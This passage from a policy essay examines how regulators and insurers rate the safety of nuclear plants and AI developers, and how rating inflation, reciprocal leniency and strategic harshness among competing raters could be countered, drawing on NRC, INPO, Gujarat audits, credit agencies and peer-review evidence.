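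Plants lose good standing faster than they regain it. A single red finding puts a plant in the fourth column, where its owner is expected to meet the commissioners within about six months and to hire outsiders to assess its safety culture. The plant stays there until the NRC has confirmed that the owner has kept its written commitments, even if the original findings are closed. For up to two years afterwards, the NRC can add as many as 200 hours of inspection.

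The rules also limit the NRC's discretion. Staff need approval from the agency's most senior official to depart from what a plant's column prescribes, and that official must tell the commissioners. The matrix does not include INPO's grade, although NRC inspectors can read INPO's reports.

Inspectors must still judge whether a problem is serious enough to record. King reports that the NRC's regions once differed widely in how many green findings they recorded, with the gap peaking in 2013. Training narrowed the gap, but staff still thought the criteria were open to interpretation.

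### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The matrix now separates very few plants from the rest. For 2025, the NRC (2026) placed 90 of the 95 reactors in the first column, five in the second and none in a worse one. The plants may well deserve these ratings. According to King, the average number of findings worse than green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. Part of that decline came from the NRC reassessing its thresholds for security findings, but King attributes much of it to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous.

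Recent rule changes make it easier to stay in the top columns. In January 2026, the commissioners decided to stop counting white findings that a plant identifies itself, and to stop moving a plant to the third column for having several white results. The first change rewards owners for looking for and reporting their own problems, but it also lets a plant with a real weakness keep a perfect record. The second is harder to defend, since several small failures in one plant may have a common cause, such as poor management, that no single finding reveals. The NRC still expects the owner to look for such a cause when the white results fall in the same area of safety.

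The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* explains that new screening criteria will also lead inspectors to record fewer findings of very low significance, although plants must still correct every violation. Each such finding matters little, but the NRC uses their number as a warning sign. For example, it identifies a pattern of human error when a plant has at least 20 findings of that kind in a year. If inspectors record fewer findings and the threshold stays at 20, fewer plants will reach it even if their staff make as many mistakes as before. The commissioners have told NRC staff to reconsider the thresholds.

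The baseline inspections are shrinking too. In July 2025, inspectors began checking the minimum number of items each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number. The larger cut followed in March 2026. The NRC trusts plants in the first column to fix most problems through their own corrective programmes, but Herrera told staff to inspect those programmes only every three years, with two fewer people on the team. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), plants will also take over from the NRC in leading the mock attacks that test their security after 2028 at the latest, with the NRC observing.

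Harrington's model suggests that these cuts could make operators less careful. The penalties for a bad finding have not changed much, but inspectors have less chance of making one. In the factory example, cutting inspections of the light group by 38 percent reduces the number of factories obeying the rule from 20 to about 13. Reactors differ from these factories in many ways, most obviously in that their owners lose a fortune if they have an accident. But the effect should be in the same direction wherever fear of a bad finding keeps an operator careful.

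Even baseline inspections that apply to every operator depend on having enough inspectors. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* that the NRC rated itself red on completing its 2025 baseline inspections, which it blamed on the federal government shutdown. In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety, security and independent oversight.

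### Proposals for AI developers

No US federal agency routinely inspects frontier AI developers, so federal regulators cannot reward a good rating by excusing them from inspections. American proposals therefore tend to offer a safe harbour from lawsuits or a waiver of rules instead.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when customers misused their models. Ball worries that courts would otherwise make AI policy one lawsuit at a time, with little technical expertise and unpredictable results.

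A developer would lose the protection if it lost its certificate. The government could also revoke the licence of a private certifier that ignored its clients' failings, and all its clients would then lose their protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, though it might also make the government reluctant to act against one that certified most of the industry.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, follows a similar plan. In an early version, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. The attorney general could revoke an organisation's designation if it lost its independence from the industry, its methods became obsolete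 or a model it had certified caused significant harm.

The European Union comes closer to letting companies earn lighter regulation. Its AI Act imposes duties on every provider of general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show that they comply with the Act by some other means and may get more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

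A company that signs the code is making a promise, though, and does not need to be rated first, so the relief begins before there is any evidence of performance. The Commission's AI Office can withdraw its trust from a signatory that breaks its commitments, and the underlying legal duties apply throughout.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would also lighten developers' burdens. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using AI. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder their products. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

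| Proposal | Relief | Whose judgment it depends on | How a developer could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A private body licensed by the government | It loses its certificate, or the body loses its licence |
| SB 813 (early version) | A defence against claims for injury and property damage | A private body designated by the attorney general | Its model is no longer certified |
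| EU code of practice | Simpler supervision and possibly lower fines | The company's own commitment, monitored by the AI Office | It breaks its commitments |
| RISE Act | Protection from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI | No rater; the developer must publish technical documents about its model | It fails to keep the documents up to date, or acts recklessly |
| SANDBOX Act | Temporary waivers from federal rules | Federal agencies and the White House science office | It breaks the terms of the waiver |

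None of these proposals uses a graded peer safety rating. Ball's framework and SB 813 come closest, because an outside body would judge the developer's safety practice, but only as pass or fail.

Protection from lawsuits could also undermine a liability pool. Suppose a customer uses a certified model to cause $5 billion of damage. If the safe harbour applies, the developer owes nothing, the pool pays nothing and the victims bear the loss unless someone else compensates them. The other members would have less reason to care how carefully the developer had worked, and the pool would have no reason to charge more for that risk. If a good rating instead earned the developer fewer inspections or quicker approvals, the developer would remain liable, so the pool would still have an interest in its safety.

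Losing a certificate, like losing a ship's class, is a severe penalty for a small failure, so a certifier may prefer to overlook a modest weakness. OSHA had a milder version of this problem with its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) and usually let sites stay in. The NRC can respond to a white finding, which has low to moderate safety significance, with one more inspection, and this makes the finding much easier to report.

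## Why ratings rise when money depends on them

OSHA's regional offices had little to gain from removing a site from the Voluntary Protection Programs. A liability pool that ties contributions to ratings would put similar pressure on its rater, because every member would want a better rating and few people would argue for a worse one. This would likely cause rating inflation, a rise in ratings without a matching rise in safety.

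Ratings are compressed when most of them bunch near the top of the scale, and inflated when they rise without a matching improvement in safety. Suppose ten members of a pool each have a base contribution of $10 million. Five have a good rating and pay 0.9 times the base, while the other five have a poor rating and pay 1.1 times the base, so the pool collects $100 million. If the rater becomes more generous and gives all ten the good rating, the pool collects only $90 million to cover the same risk, and careless members pay no more than careful ones. If all ten get the good rating because the five poor performers have really improved, the ratings are just as compressed but not inflated, and the lower income is fair.

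Ratings can also inflate without bunching, if every company moves up one step on a long scale. An insurer that noticed this could correct for it by raising its base price. Becker and Milbourn (2011) point out in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that contracts and regulations that refer to a particular grade are harder to correct, because they rely on the grade keeping the same meaning.

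### Are INPO's grades inflated?

INPO's grades were certainly compressed around 2010, when most of them fell in the top two categories. It is harder to tell whether they were also inflated. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that over the previous 30 years US nuclear plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and that what it calls collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. It also notes that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Plants may have improved while INPO's grading also became more generous.

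Several checks could help separate the two explanations.

| Check | Result if plants improved | Result if grading softened |
|---|---|---|
| Ask today's evaluators to grade old reports without seeing the original grades | Much the same grades as before | Higher grades than before |
| Compare plants that got a 2 in 1990 with plants that got a 2 in 2010 | Similar safety records | Worse records in 2010 |
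| Have outsiders evaluate some plants again, using INPO's criteria | Similar grades on average | Lower grades on average |
| Look at grades before and after NEIL introduced its discount | Grades follow the plants' performance | Grades jump although performance does not |

The first check could also show that INPO has become stricter, if today's evaluators gave the old reports lower grades. The high grades of 2010 would then understate how much plants had improved. INPO has the records for most of these checks, but confidentiality prevents outsiders from doing them.

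### Where the pressure comes from

A company that chooses and pays its rater can switch to another after a bad rating, so the rater has a reason to be lenient. Classification societies have the same incentive. Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

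INPO faces less of this pressure. Its members pay for it according to how many reactors they own, and its 2010 budget of $99 million came to just under $1 million per reactor. A plant cannot hire a more lenient rater, and an owner that left INPO over a bad grade would put its property insurance at risk.

Even a rater with a secure income needs the goodwill of the companies it rates. INPO relies on plants to lend it engineers and to speak openly about their problems. An evaluator who hesitates between a 2 and a 3 knows that the 3, the worse grade, may damage relations with people INPO will need again. An honest evaluator may still lean towards the 2. Research by Max Bazerman and colleagues suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests.

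Companies also prepare for the test. If a factory knows when an inspector will measure its smoke, it can run its boilers more gently that day. The reading will be accurate for that day but will understate how much the factory usually smokes. Preparation does no harm if the improvement lasts, since a plant that repairs its pumps before an evaluation still has working pumps afterwards. But a company gets the same discount whether or not the improvement lasts, and temporary improvements are usually cheaper.

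People may also become less candid when a bad grade costs money. INPO officials raised a similar concern about publishing their evaluation reports, telling GAO that a company held publicly accountable would become defensive to protect its "financial viability and public credibility", and that INPO would then learn less from it and from other companies. The officials had an interest in keeping the reports secret, and GAO did not test their opinions.

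An insurance premium should have a weaker effect on ratings than publication, because the insurer can keep the grade private and spare the company embarrassment. But admitting a problem would still cost the company money. NEIL's experience is mildly reassuring, since INPO's members would be unlikely to let the insurer have their evaluation reports if its discount had ruined candour, although the discount may be too small to matter much. Some employees in OSHA's programme described pressure not to report injuries, which is a warning about larger rewards. A price difference large enough to make a company invest in safety may also make it hide problems.

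### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings.

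The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

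In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system, where auditors did not know their work might be rechecked. The first two rows of the table are for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke.

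| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. An insurer that offers a discount to companies at or above a certain grade could look for a similar cluster of companies that barely qualify.

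The new system greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it. Attracting better auditors does not fully explain the reduction, since some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants researchers assigned to them than at the plants that hired them.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants'. J-PAL, the research network Duflo and colleagues belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The size is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

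Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times. More honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

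The trial tested all the changes together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the colleges might collude with auditors if the system ran for longer than two years.

Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the research, the state now assigns auditors at random, pays them a predetermined fee and has academic auditors recheck their work. 3ie's summary does not mention the accuracy bonus. 3ie attributes the reform partly to local conditions, including wide agreement among regulators, industry and auditors that the old system was failing. An industry that is happy with its ratings may be harder to persuade.

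Safety ratings would also be harder to recheck than pollution readings. A pollution reading has a correct value, within measurement error, but two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a plant's managers are self-critical enough. If a second team graded a single plant one grade lower, that would be weak evidence that the first team had been lenient. Lower grades at most plants would be much stronger evidence.

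### When credit-rating agencies compete

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default on its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Becker and Milbourn studied how the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), changed their ratings as a third, Fitch, grew. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings across industries.

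When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, the established agencies rated companies an average of 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step. The effect shrank to about one in nine after the researchers allowed for each company's finances and other lasting differences between companies.

The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

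Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects to lose future business to a rival gains less from being accurate today, especially since mistakes may take years to show. Borrowers' shopping for the best rating was probably not the main cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the borrower paid. A rater may therefore become lenient even when companies cannot avoid being rated by it.

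This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because Fitch's growth wasn't randomly assigned. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the relationship and attributed it to unobserved differences between industries, not to competition. Competition may even help in some markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that found insurers' ratings improved when S&P began to compete with AM Best. An AI liability pool should still be wary of assuming that competing raters would keep each other honest, particularly if developers could choose among them.

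### Remedies and their costs

Fixed fees from a central fund prevent companies from paying more for a better rating and raters from undercutting each other by doing less work. But they also cost more, almost twice what plants had been paying in Gujarat, and someone has to set them high enough to cover a proper inspection. Higher pay alone would probably achieve little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still write a false report.

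A liability pool is well placed to pay the rater. Credit-rating agencies once charged investors, who could share the ratings with others who had not paid. In the early 1970s, around the time that cheap photocopying spread, the agencies began charging borrowers instead. A pool avoids the sharing problem because it can buy one set of ratings for all its members and include the cost in their contributions.

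Frontier AI developers are heading towards a system closer to Gujarat's old one, since the companies in the White House accord are to hire their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that lead auditors own no shares in the developer, that staff wait before moving between the auditor and the developer, and that the auditor sell the developer only limited other services. These rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but a developer that chose its auditor could still replace it after a harsh report.

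Random assignment stops companies from choosing their auditors, so a reputation for leniency no longer brings in clients. But each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a lot of time. Random assignment also needs several competent raters without ties to the company, and there may be very few for frontier AI.

Re-inspecting a sample of companies makes leniency riskier for a rater that wants to keep their goodwill. Unannounced visits also reveal improvements made only for the scheduled inspection. When INPO evaluated 66 sites every two years, rechecking 20 percent would have meant about seven extra evaluations a year. With six AI developers each rated once a year, rechecking 20 percent would mean only about one extra evaluation a year. With so few ratings, inspectors would have to recheck most of them to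 learn whether the rater was lenient.

A forced distribution limits how many companies can receive each grade. In a pool of six, a rule that only the top fifth could earn the best grade would leave room for one company. Such limits keep grades from bunching together and give evaluators an excuse to refuse a generous grade. But they also force evaluators to grade equally safe companies differently, and the distribution stays the same even if the whole industry becomes more dangerous. They also make one company's discount depend on another's poor grade, which would discourage members from sharing what they know about safety.

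Rotation replaces the rater or its staff every few years, before they become too close to the company, but the new team lacks some of its predecessor's knowledge. Rotation is also weak on its own. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common because the plant chose and paid the next firm. INPO gets some of the benefit of rotation, and loses less knowledge, by combining permanent staff with engineers who join for a single visit.

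None of these remedies makes employees more candid, and they may make employees less candid, because a company that can no longer count on a lenient rater has more to lose by volunteering a problem. A pool could charge less for weaknesses that a member reports itself than for those that inspectors find. But this, like the NRC's new rule on white findings, could let a member with a serious weakness keep a good rating.

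## Leniency and harshness when competitors rate each other

If the members of a pool rate each other, every evaluator's employer has a stake in the result. Nuclear utilities could mostly ignore this because they competed so little. AI developers compete for customers, investors and engineers, and if they shared a pool, they would also have to split its costs.

Developers could rate each other too generously, expecting the same in return (reciprocal leniency), or rate a rival too harshly to gain an advantage over it (strategic harshness). Which of these saves a developer money depends largely on how the pool turns ratings into payments.

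### A fixed total or a fixed price list

Suppose five developers of equal size, A to E, must together pay $500 million a year in proportion to their modifiers, which are higher for worse ratings. If all five have a modifier of 1, each pays $100 million. If A's engineers then evaluate B and give it a modifier of 1.4, the modifiers add up to 5.4, so B pays 1.4/5.4 of the total, or $129.6 million, and each of the others pays $92.6 million. A saves $7.4 million whether or not B deserved the rating. If the developers are all lenient with each other and every modifier falls to 0.8, nobody saves anything, because each still owes a fifth of the $500 million.

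The pool could instead use a fixed price list and charge each developer $100 million times its own modifier. A then gains nothing by marking B down, because A's bill stays at $100 million. But if all five developers have a modifier of 0.8, each pays $80 million and the pool is $100 million short.

| Modifiers | Fixed total of $500 million | Fixed price list |
|---|---|---|
| All at 1 | Each pays $100m | Each pays $100m |
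| B at 1.4, the rest at 1 | B pays $129.6m, the rest $92.6m each | B pays $140m, the rest $100m each |
| All at 0.8 | Each pays $100m | Each pays $80m, and the pool is $100m short |
| A and B at 0.8, the rest at 1 | A and B pay $87.0m each, the rest $108.7m | A and B pay $80m each, the rest $100m, and the pool is $40m short |

As the last row shows, a pact between two members pays under either rule. The two can still come out ahead if the pool later bills members for the shortfall. If the pool recovered the missing $40 million equally from all five members, A and B would each pay back $8 million of the $20 million each had saved. If all five had been lenient, each would pay back the whole $20 million and gain only a delay in payment.

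Pacts also make harshness more profitable. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates academic conferences at which authors review competing papers. It proves that when the members of a ring share their gains, the value to a member of sabotaging an outsider grows in proportion to the ring's size, while the risk of punishment stays the same. In the pool, if A and C look after each other's interests, a harsh mark for B is worth $14.8 million to them jointly.

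### Retaliation, accidents and customers

Developers would rate each other every year, so B could retaliate the next year. If B also gives A a modifier of 1.4, A and B each pay $120.7 million and the other three each pay $86.2 million. A loses more than it gained the year before, and the other three save money. If everyone retaliates until all five modifiers reach 1.4, each developer pays $100 million again, but the ratings no longer distinguish safe companies from dangerous ones.

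Fear of retaliation could deter raters from giving false low ratings, but it could just as easily make them lenient, since an accurate low rating may provoke the same retaliation.

A member that overlooks a rival's weakness may also have to help pay for any accident it causes. Suppose the weakness adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident that costs the pool $5 billion. This adds $50 million a year to the pool's expected costs, or $10 million for each of the five members if they share it equally. That is close to what A and B would each save through their pact. But A and B would save the money this year, while the accident will probably not happen for a long time, if ever. A lenient rater can also protect itself by telling the rival about the weakness in private and leaving the modifier unchanged.

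Commercial advantage could easily outweigh all these sums. If a developer with $20 billion in annual sales lost 1 percent of them because of a bad grade, its competitors could gain $200 million in sales. A fixed price list does not reduce this motive to grade competitors harshly. Keeping the grades confidential would help, as long as nobody leaked them.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

American accounting firms had a system of this kind until the early 2000s. Firms that audited companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, had to be reviewed by other accountants every three years. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's own body, ran the programme and published the reviewers' opinions.

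Its most notorious opinion concerned Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its competitor Deloitte & Touche had given it a clean review. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*, Deloitte had examined 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. The board that oversaw the programme had sent three or four of its own auditors to watch. Deloitte had also done Andersen's previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems.

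Deloitte did find shortcomings in how Andersen documented some procedures, communicated with clients' audit committees and obtained written assurances from managers, but none of them changed its overall opinion, according to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002). SEC staff had similarly complained that reviews of the five largest firms often contained major mistakes that were ignored in the final assessment, CNN (2002) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

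This looks like leniency, since Deloitte was not harsh despite having a commercial reason to be. But reviewers mainly interviewed staff and inspected a sample of the paperwork, so an honest reviewer could also miss one disastrous client. Large firms were also sometimes harsh on each other. PricewaterhouseCoopers found many violations of auditing standards at KPMG, including five audits that the SEC said should have been invalid because of conflicts of interest. A letter quoted in CFO magazine called these the worst results for a large firm in 15 years.

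Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, studied the programme as a whole, using 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and excluding Andersen's. In 914 of them, the reviewer was a single accounting firm, which the firm under review could choose. The Institute banned firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of this ban.

| Opinion | Reviews | Average change in number of clients over the next year |
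|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Some significant weaknesses, none serious | 507 | −0.3% |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Only 4 percent of firms got one of the two worst opinions, but more than half had at least one weakness on the public record. Clients seem to have learned something from the opinions, since they did not move towards the better firms in the year before publication and afterwards reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Firms whose clients had been in trouble with the SEC over misleading accounts were also less likely to have a clean opinion, but the SEC may have used the opinions to decide whom to investigate, which weakens this as evidence that the opinions were accurate.

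Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers gave worse opinions to firms they competed with. They counted two firms as competitors if both were national or if their offices were close together. The effect was stronger when "close" meant within 50 miles than when it meant within 150. The harshness could be strategic, because a bad opinion lost a firm clients and a nearby reviewer might hope to win them.

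Hilary and Lennox worry more about the opposite error, that reviewers with no competitive interest failed to report real problems. Some evidence supports them, since firms could object to an unfair review in a letter to the Institute and none in the sample did. Competitors may therefore have been stricter without inventing problems. But firms usually chose their own reviewers, so those that picked a competitor may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the opinions they received.

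Firms that reviewed others received better opinions than firms that did not. They may have been better firms, or reviewers may have been lenient with each other despite a ban on two firms reviewing each other, which could not prevent less direct exchanges. If A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, nobody has broken the rule, but all three have reason to be lenient.

The programme ended after the Enron scandal. The overseeing board acknowledged that many people summed up peer review as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". In 2002 Congress gave the job of inspecting these auditors to a new independent regulator. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the new regulator still used the peer reviews to decide which weaker firms to target in its first round of inspections.

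### Buyers and sellers

Online marketplaces provide much larger samples. Buyers and sellers on eBay once rated each other openly, so whoever rated second could retaliate against a bad rating. *Bias and Reciprocity in Online Reviews* (Fradkin, Grewal and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 20 percent of buyers' negative reviews led to a negative review from the seller. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. A liability pool could not do the same if it wanted every member to rate others.

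Airbnb tested a different remedy in a randomised experiment. In the control group, guests and hosts could read each other's reviews before writing their own. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted them or a deadline had passed. Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests in the treatment group included negative comments 12 percent more often and hosts 17 percent more often. Guests also gave 31 percent fewer one-star ratings, because they could no longer punish a host for a lukewarm review.

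Hiding the reviews therefore reduced both leniency and revenge. But the overall effect was small. Guests' average rating fell by 0.25 percent, about a hundredth of a star. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) found that the more honest feedback did not drive bad hosts or guests off the platform.

Simultaneous reveal would probably work less well among AI developers. A guest and a host rarely meet again, so hiding the first review until the second is submitted removes almost every chance to retaliate. Developers would rate each other again the following year and could retaliate then for the marks they had received.

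Raters can also be lenient without striking a bargain. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, clients' public ratings of freelancers rose steadily until, in 2014, 80.7 percent of them were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients feel bad about leaving a low rating that could keep someone from getting work. Private feedback, which harmed freelancers' prospects less, did not rise in the same way. An engineer who likes the people at a rival company may feel the same reluctance about giving a bad mark that would cost the company $30 million.

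### The art-exhibition game

The laboratory experiment in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) comes closest to testing the payment rule. Its 144 participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions and reviewed each other's work. In each round, every reviewer anonymously scored three pictures from 0 to 10. Pictures with high scores went on display and earned money for the participants who drew them. Balietti describes the design in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, published in The Conversation.

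In one version of the experiment, every displayed picture earned a fixed reward, much as a price list fixes what each member of a pool pays. In the competitive version, the people whose pictures were displayed split the reward, so one person's success reduced the others' earnings, as when pool members share a fixed total. Reviewers there deliberately gave lower scores to people who had submitted to the same exhibition. Olckers and Walsh (2022) note in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey of research on competitors who judge each other, that reviewers did this only when they had to split the prize.

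Competition also made reviewers disagree more. The researchers asked 620 outsiders to rate the pictures independently. Judging by their ratings, reviewers in the competitive version rejected more good pictures, while those in the other version accepted more poor ones. But competition made the pictures more varied and innovative.

Participants who drew pictures for small sums may behave differently from engineers who investigate a competitor's safety practice. A picture also has no correct score, so an unfair mark is easy to defend. But Olckers and Walsh describe similar behaviour in real workplaces and markets. Employees competing for a promotion gave co-workers lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favoured friends and family. Rivalry and friendship can both distort ratings within the same group.

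### Rules that ignore a member's own report

A pool can remove one motive for harshness by adopting a rule that no member's report affects that member's own payment. Economists call such a rule impartial.

In the five-developer example, the pool could calculate A's bill as if B's modifier were 1, whatever modifier A gave B. A then pays $100 million. The pool uses the reported 1.4 to calculate everyone else's bill, so B still pays $129.6 million and C, D and E pay $92.6 million each. The payments total $507.4 million, and the extra $7.4 million, which A would otherwise have saved, goes into a reserve. If A had instead given B a modifier of 0.8, the pool would have collected $495.8 million and drawn $4.2 million from the reserve.

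This version is crude because it discards what A knows when calculating A's bill and doesn't replace it. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) developed a better rule for dividing a gain or a cost. Each member reports only how much the others should pay relative to each other, for example that B should pay 1.4 times as much as C. If all the reports are consistent with one another, the rule divides the bill in those proportions.

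With three members, only one rule meets these conditions, and it collects less than the full bill whenever the members disagree. With four or more, de Clippel and colleagues found many rules that collect exactly the full bill. For five developers, the pool splits the $500 million into five parts of $100 million and makes each developer responsible for the remainder of one part. For A's part, the pool ignores A's report, uses the other reports to calculate what B, C, D and E owe, and charges A whatever is left. It repeats this for the other four parts. A's report never changes A's own total, but it affects how much the others pay.

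The table shows the results if A says B should pay 1.4 times as much as each of the others, while B, C, D and E say everyone should pay the same. In the first two rows, A alone sets B's modifier. In the third, the pool averages the reports, which is the main reason B's bill rises so much less.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C, D and E each pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to modifiers | $92.6m | $129.6m | $92.6m | $500m |
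| The same, but ignoring A's mark in A's bill | $100m | $129.6m | $92.6m | $507.4m |
| Exact impartial rule | $100m | $106.5m | $97.8m | $500m |

If the pool used the median report instead of the average, A's mark would count for less, but B would still pay $103.6 million. Each part of the bill leaves out one developer's report, so some comparisons rest on only two reports, and the median of two is their average.

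Impartial rules stop A from changing its own bill, but A and B can still agree to lower each other's. If they give each other a modifier of 0.8 under the crude version, each pays $83.3 million, less than the $87.0 million they would have paid without the impartial rule. A rule designed to prevent harshness can therefore make a lenient pact slightly more profitable. It also doesn't remove the commercial motive, and a rater whose ratings can't affect its own bill has no financial reason to be accurate.

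### Paying raters to be accurate

Peer prediction is meant to give raters a reason to report honestly. It pays them according to how their reports compare with other people's reports on the same subject, so the pool does not need to know the true answer.

Suppose C and D each send a team to evaluate B, and the pool pays both teams a bonus if their grades match. They could collect it every time by always writing a 2. To prevent this, the pool can subtract the same bonus whenever C's grade for B matches D's grade for a different company. If honest teams' grades match 80 percent of the time for the same company and 50 percent of the time for different companies, they earn 30 percent of the bonus on average. Teams that always write a 2 earn nothing, because their grades match in both comparisons.

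If a dishonest team gave up that 30 percent, the bonus would need to be about $25 million per evaluation to outweigh the $7.4 million A could save under a fixed total, and more if A could also win customers from B. Raters could also cheat by copying last year's grades. The copied grades would match more often for the same company than for different companies, so raters would earn the bonus without looking at anyone's safety practice.

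### Five companies that know each other

Both remedies work less well in small pools. In a pool of five, only three developers are left to compare any given pair, and the exact impartial rule sometimes leaves out one of those three. A single dishonest report can therefore have a large effect, and two dishonest developers can outvote the third even if the pool uses the median. Peer prediction needs many evaluations to establish how often grades match by chance, and five developers would produce only a few each year.

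Assigning evaluators at random helped with hired auditors in Gujarat, but it protects a small pool much less than a large one. Suppose each company has one ally, and two other companies are drawn at random from the pool to rate it. Among five developers, the ally has a 50 percent chance of being drawn. Among the 26 companies that ran US reactors around 2010, the chance would have been 8 percent. Li and colleagues found that even a large pool loses this protection if raters can ask for particular assignments. Among 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 won 0.24 percent of its papers through collusion when assignment was random, and 71 percent when organisers granted 30 percent of the allies' requests.

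The raters would also be easy to recognise. An evaluator who spends two weeks at a company cannot be anonymous, and engineers at the leading AI developers often know each other from previous jobs. If B gets a poor grade after visits from two rivals, it knows the grade came from one or both of them, and it can retaliate the following year or offer one of them a truce.

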